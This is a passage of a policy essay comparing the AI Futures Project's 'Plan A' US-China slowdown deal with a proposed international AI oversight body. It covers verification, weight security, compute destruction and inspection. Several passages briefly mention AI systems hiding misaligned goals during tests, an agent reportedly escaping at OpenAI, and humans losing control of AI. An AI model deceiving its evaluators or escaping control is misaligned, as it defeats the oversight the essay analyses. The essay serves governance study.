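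A host that seized one of the partnership's few main sites would get the model and perhaps most of the staff, though members with licensed copies could carry on without the host. A government would have little reason to seize EFAI's research, which it could read for free. Defection is the more likely problem, because the GPU-hours come from public computers in the member countries. A new government in Berlin or Rome could stop supplying its share.

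## Control without joint development: Plan A and an oversight body

Two proposals from 2026 aim to control frontier AI without a joint laboratory. In July, the AI Futures Project's *Plan A* set out how the United States and China could slow AI down together while dozens of companies around the world caught up with the leading ones. In September, leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of AI models. They also suggested an international body that would supervise the companies but build no models of its own. If either proposal worked, nobody would have to host, guard or trust a shared developer.

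### A slowdown agreed by two rivals

The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters led by Daniel Kokotajlo, fears an intelligence explosion, in which AI takes over AI research and each improvement speeds up the next. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo gives a 50 per cent chance that AI will have fully automated AI research by the end of 2028. He thinks people would then probably lose control of AI, and that if they kept control, a handful of them could end up ruling everyone else.

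The group wrote its plan as a story. The two governments reach a deal in 2029, declare their AI chips and let each other check the declarations. All training stops for about six months, then resumes under a ban on intelligence explosions, and companies must publish almost all their research. Development pauses again in the mid-2030s, once AI outperforms top human experts, and those systems work out how to control stronger ones. Superintelligence arrives in 2040, though the governments could wait longer if nobody had worked out how to control it. Even with this slowdown, only 8 per cent of Americans still have jobs by 2036 or 2037.

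A story makes the gaps in a plan easier to spot. But a writer can easily design a story to favour a particular outcome, as the critic Séb Krier objects in a passage quoted in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*.

### Why its authors prefer many laboratories to one

MacAskill's project could slow down because no rival would be close behind, and it would lose that freedom if one caught up. Under Plan A, companies could slow down because they could see their rivals doing the same, so a company that hid its work would undermine the slowdown, even though one that caught up would not.

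Kokotajlo expects most power eventually to come from controlling AI, so whoever controlled a single dominant developer would control nearly everything. Several companies in different countries with similar AI could keep each other in check. He also rejects a global regulator, and would instead have each country regulate its own companies while the other countries monitored.

Publishing research would also give companies less reason to use a dangerous method, according to the *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*. Today's models write out much of their reasoning in words, which people can monitor. A model that reasoned in numbers nobody could read might be more efficient, so each company has a reason to develop one before its rivals do. If every company had to publish immediately, the first to succeed would gain no lasting lead, and the others would know whether anyone was trying to build such a model.

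This works well against racing between companies that follow the rules, but less well against misuse, which Kokotajlo considers mostly manageable except for biological weapons. Plan A would spread frontier AI to more companies, but it would also ban further releases of advanced open-weight models like Moonshot's.

### Published methods, guarded weights

Plan A would protect model weights from even the best state hackers but largely give up on keeping methods secret. Approved models would run for customers in one set of data centres, and only the models' answers could leave, after being checked. Research and training would take place in another set, where American and Chinese monitors would log everything. Outsiders could request the code and records of experiments, but no human could view the weights.

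The plan would cap all data leaving the research sites at a total of about one megabyte per second. Users would bid for that capacity, and the operators would publish a copy of whatever went out. Even a thief who won every auction would need nearly 12 days to send out a one-terabyte model. That isn't long, so the plan also depends on somebody noticing weights disguised as ordinary data in the published copies.

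The group guesses that about 67 per cent of progress in methods would leak to secret projects under this system. It guesses that 47 per cent would leak if researchers worked inside a guarded boundary but could go home, and auditors released only edited reports. The figure would fall to 14 per cent only if researchers and auditors were confined to the site and could not communicate with the outside. The group says that its members are not security experts and that these numbers are very rough. But if they are about right, a guarded boundary and edited reports would prevent less than a third of the leaks that full publication would cause, which is discouraging for any joint laboratory whose scientists eventually go home.

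### Checking for hidden chips

Kokotajlo estimates that about 99 per cent of the computing power useful for AI progress is in large data centres, which governments could declare and inspect. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) finds that states could probably verify compliance with rules there within a few years if they made a serious effort. One scheme would put monitoring hardware in data centres and add a jointly verified centre that could check secret information without revealing it. For instance, that centre could rerun a sample of a company's declared work and report only whether the results matched.

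Secret training on scattered devices is a smaller worry. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* cites Plan A's estimate that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10 per cent of the world's phones and computers, too many for anyone to organise secretly.

A government could still hide chips. *Additional research for Plan A* estimates that a covert Chinese effort could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power. According to Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, the AI Futures Project believes that ten times the computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. By that rule, a secret project with 1 per cent of the world's supply would be 25 times slower than a project with all of it. The secret project would need 25 years to produce superintelligence if the full supply could do it in a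 year, and about two years if the full supply could do it in a month.

Kokotajlo replies to critics that anyone who thinks a small hidden project could quickly reach superintelligence should be even more afraid of today's race, in which the leading companies have far more chips.

But Forethought calculates that the supply of computing power would grow about a hundredfold under the deal between 2030 and 2033. A government that could still hide 1 per cent of it in 2033 would have as much as the whole world had in 2030, along with most of the published methods. The hidden share should fall, because new chips come from a few factories and are easier to count than old ones, but it would have to fall by a factor of 100 to keep the secret project from growing.

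### Destroying each other's data centres

The extra chips would also make a collapse of the deal more dangerous. Forethought calculates that an intelligence explosion that would take a year in 2030 would take two weeks in 2033 (25 times faster) and less than a day in 2040 (about 600 times faster).

Plan A's remedy is "mutually assured compute destruction". Chips made after the deal would stop working unless they kept receiving a code from the rival country. The United States would also build its new data centres in a country such as Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would build in a country such as Canada. If the deal collapsed, each side could switch off the other's new chips or overrun the data centres holding them, without firing missiles at the other's territory.

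Under the 1946 plan for the Atomic Development Authority, rivals would have responded to a seizure with seizures of their own, bringing everyone closer to a bomb, whereas a similar crisis under Plan A would leave everyone with fewer chips.

The threat may not be believable, though. A nuclear power refrains from attacking because its victim would retaliate. Forethought points out that under Plan A the victim of cheating would have to strike first, so the fear of retaliation would protect the cheat. The victim would have to act within days or even hours, and the cheat could copy its weights and new methods elsewhere beforehand. To stop the cheat from rebuilding, the victim would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then could be most of the physical economy.

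China would have an additional reason to hesitate. In the story, China has more than half as much computing power as the United States by 2040. If both sides lost their exposed chips, each would have only the reserves that the deal does not put at risk, and China's would be a tenth the size of America's.

Kokotajlo replies that destroying chips should be expensive, because otherwise governments would do it over a tariff dispute. If it is expensive, they would do it only to stop something terrifying, so projects that were merely worrying might go ahead. He concedes that regulators might approve a dangerous project because a company had persuaded them it was safe, and this is the failure he fears most.

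Forethought would begin by banning new data centres and chip factories, while letting AI improve slowly through better methods. If the agreement collapsed, the result would be less explosive because rivals would need time to build these facilities. Kokotajlo finds this reasonable but notes that nobody can uninvent a method, and that plentiful chips would let developers use safer designs that need ten times as much computing. Forethought's order still seems the better starting point, because governments could add chips later but would be very reluctant to scrap chips they already had.

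### How would the two governments settle a dispute?

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A describes in detail how chips would be destroyed but has no procedure for settling disagreements before that point. In one episode of the story, a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI to learn on the job. This alarms American regulators but not Chinese ones, so the two presidents bargain and threaten until both agree to ban it. The essay likens relying on such bargaining to "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". Dangerous training runs are also harder to identify than missile launches, which radar can detect, because only experts can judge the danger and they often disagree.

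One of Plan A's authors replied that even this loose arrangement would be better than the present situation, and invited better ideas. He may be right, but governments would have to sign the deal first. Each would be giving its main rival the power to cripple its economy, and would want to know when that power could be used. A voting rule would be hard to write because two equal parties can deadlock, and neither would want other countries to cast the deciding vote.

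The essay's author also objects to the monitoring. Plan A would limit fully private AI use, in which the operator keeps no record of queries, to the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips worldwide, but would allow a million times as many, up to 100 billion, for use without that protection. The reply was that the plan could work with a much larger private share.

Critics disagree about which country would refuse. The essay argues that China, which leads in many industries, probably wouldn't accept such an invasive deal just to avoid falling behind in AI. Forethought worries that China would gain too much, because it would get American methods and nearly catch up in chips. Both objections could be right, in which case neither country would accept the deal.

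*Plan A by AI 2040* is more hopeful. It argues that the case against a deal is no stronger than the case against limiting nuclear weapons was in the late 1940s, and that the Baruch Plan was not hopelessly far from working. Zaidi and Dafoe's history suggests otherwise, since by mid-1946 neither the US nor the Soviet government much wanted the plan.

Plan A puts the chance that something like it happens at between 5 and 20 per cent, and Kokotajlo cites roughly a 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe even if it does. The team behind it has also played about ten games that began with the two governments already interested in such a deal. These went better on average than games without one, but not always. In roughly two, the players limited computing power without opening up the research and made little progress on safety. A new American administration then lifted the limits, and AI took over.

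### The call for a supervisor

An oversight body would require much less of governments than a joint developer would. *A CERN for AI is a distraction* argues that they should push for an inspectorate like the IAEA instead, and some have taken a step in that direction. On 22 September, leaders and ministers of 21 countries and the European Commission issued a statement, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, counts 22 countries. The signatories included the leaders of Norway, Finland, Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, the Netherlands and Singapore.

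The signatories wanted AI companies to test every frontier model before release and give qualified outside experts enough access to assess its risks. Governments would agree on common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and ensure every region had access to trusted expertise. The signatories also asked UN members to consider a new international body that would set standards, verify compliance, and call states together when AI passed agreed levels of ability.

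The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign, so the companies that make the leading closed and open-weight models are based in countries that have not accepted the idea. At the UN the same day, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. Britain may still take part in something similar, since its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he wanted to broker a global agreement while his country chairs the G20.

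In September, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing" of AI. On 23 November he asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, within a year (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). He had already given his farewell address, so his successor will have to hold governments to that deadline.

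### What can a body without models find out?

An outside body could learn a good deal from hardware alone. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists what inspectors could check now or soon, including how much computing power a developer has, roughly where it is, and how much goes to training. But *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* says such totals would probably not be enough. Inspectors could learn little from them about what a model can do. For example, by Epoch's estimate, Kimi K2.5 nearly matched GPT-5 with about one eleventh of the computing power.

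The body would have to use a model to judge its abilities, but it wouldn't need a model of its own. Britain's AI Security Institute doesn't have one, and it has assessed both Mythos Preview and Kimi K3.1 Pro. It could download Kimi, but it needed Anthropic's cooperation to test Mythos. An international body would need a legal right to the kind of access Anthropic gave, including to models that companies use internally and never sell. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* notes that the best information about AI doing AI research stays inside the companies.

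Questions and answers may not be enough either. Kokotajlo warns that a capable model whose goals differ from its developers' might hide the difference during tests, and Ho and colleagues note that studying a model's inner workings requires the weights. If every developer had to send its weights to the supervisor, the supervisor would hold the largest collection of dangerous AI in the world without having trained any of it. One theft could then expose every company's models, which would be a worse form of Ho and colleagues' original problem.

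Inspectors could avoid this by testing the model inside the developer's data centre and leaving with only the results. The weights would be no easier to steal, but the inspectors would still learn about the developer's methods. An American company would be unlikely to welcome a Chinese inspector who might later work for Moonshot, but an inspectorate that excluded Chinese experts would have trouble persuading China to accept its findings.

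The inspectors would also have to be highly skilled. The 1946 consultants expected able scientists to avoid such work, and AI companies can pay far more than an international agency. Kokotajlo adds that monthly audits would leave a company unsupervised between visits, and that developers could disguise dangerous training as harmless safety research. He would rather let rival companies and the public read the records too, because they have more expertise and more reason to find fault. But they would also learn the methods and might copy them, so a supervisor has to weigh that risk against the chance that a smaller group of reviewers would miss something.

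AI could do some of the auditing. A model could read a developer's private records, answer one agreed question and then delete itself, as Kokotajlo suggests for government searches of personal data. This would protect secrets better than a human inspector would. But the supervisor would have to borrow a frontier model from one of the companies it checks, or rely on an open-weight model that is months behind and might be easier to fool.

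### What could it enforce?

The body described in the September statement could warn of a danger, but it would be up to governments to respond. A developer's home government could block a release by law. The other members could only keep the product out of their own markets, a step that Aguirre wants every country to take against companies that fail basic safety requirements. The EU and Canada are valuable markets, so an American company might well accept tests to keep selling there.

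Market access would give the body little power over an open-weight model, though, because people can download it from anywhere and the developer may earn nothing from them. Controlling market access also would not stop a company from using a dangerous model internally. If the members excluded a leading model, their own hospitals and software firms would lose access to it, while hackers elsewhere could still use it.

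Some companies say they want common rules. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) reports that on 30 November OpenAI's leaders proposed that laboratories share limits on AI ability. A developer would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped. It wants shared rules so that cautious laboratories don't fall behind.

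The proposal does not specify an initial limit, a penalty or who would check compliance, though a supervisor could at least do the checking. OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity scores would be easy to compare but could miss important gains in ability. For example, Kimi K3.1 Pro became much better at hacking by practicing on tasks, and such practice need not make a model better at predicting text.

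### Talks between Washington and Beijing

GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026) finds that governments with very different systems worry about the same extreme dangers, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. In May, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the US and China would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists. Trump's June order envisaged giving the government access to new models up to 30 days before release, but rejected compulsory licensing.

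After a summit in September, the United States announced a regular AI dialogue with China and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios. The presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Bessent said they had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included this.

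An incident channel would serve one of the purposes in the September statement, and the two countries could use it to share test methods without showing each other their models. Plan A would require them to open their data centres to each other, and nothing they have announced comes close. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then ask China to match it. Doing so would be more convincing than proposing restraint while racing, and the United States would not have to wait for a treaty.

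### Plan A and the supervisor against the five tests

Plan A covers the AI of both leading powers, so it easily passes the capability test. It is less certain to make them feel safer, because each could wreck the other's economy. The oversight body would have no powerful technology, and its influence would depend entirely on how governments responded to its warnings.

Plan A leaves authority with national governments, and the two strongest would make the final decisions. Other countries could observe and object, but Mongolia and Canada would gain more influence than most because they could destroy the data centres on their soil. An oversight body would have a broader claim to represent the world if the UN created it, though that claim would be weak in the two countries it most needed to inspect.

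Plan A would strictly contain model weights but do almost nothing to contain methods. A supervisor that never copied the models would add little risk, but it would also do little to stop a company from losing one.

Plan A offers unusually wide access. Anyone could buy time in a research data centre and run experiments on unfinished models, which is more than Ho and colleagues proposed for members of the Collaborative. The supervisor would share expertise and warnings but no AI, so a country without a frontier developer would depend on foreign suppliers as much as before.

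A host that raided the supervisor's offices would find test results, perhaps including unrepaired flaws, but no model. A government is more likely to defect by telling its companies to stop admitting inspectors. The other members would notice at once, but they would know nothing about what those companies built next and would have no frontier model of their own to defend themselves with.
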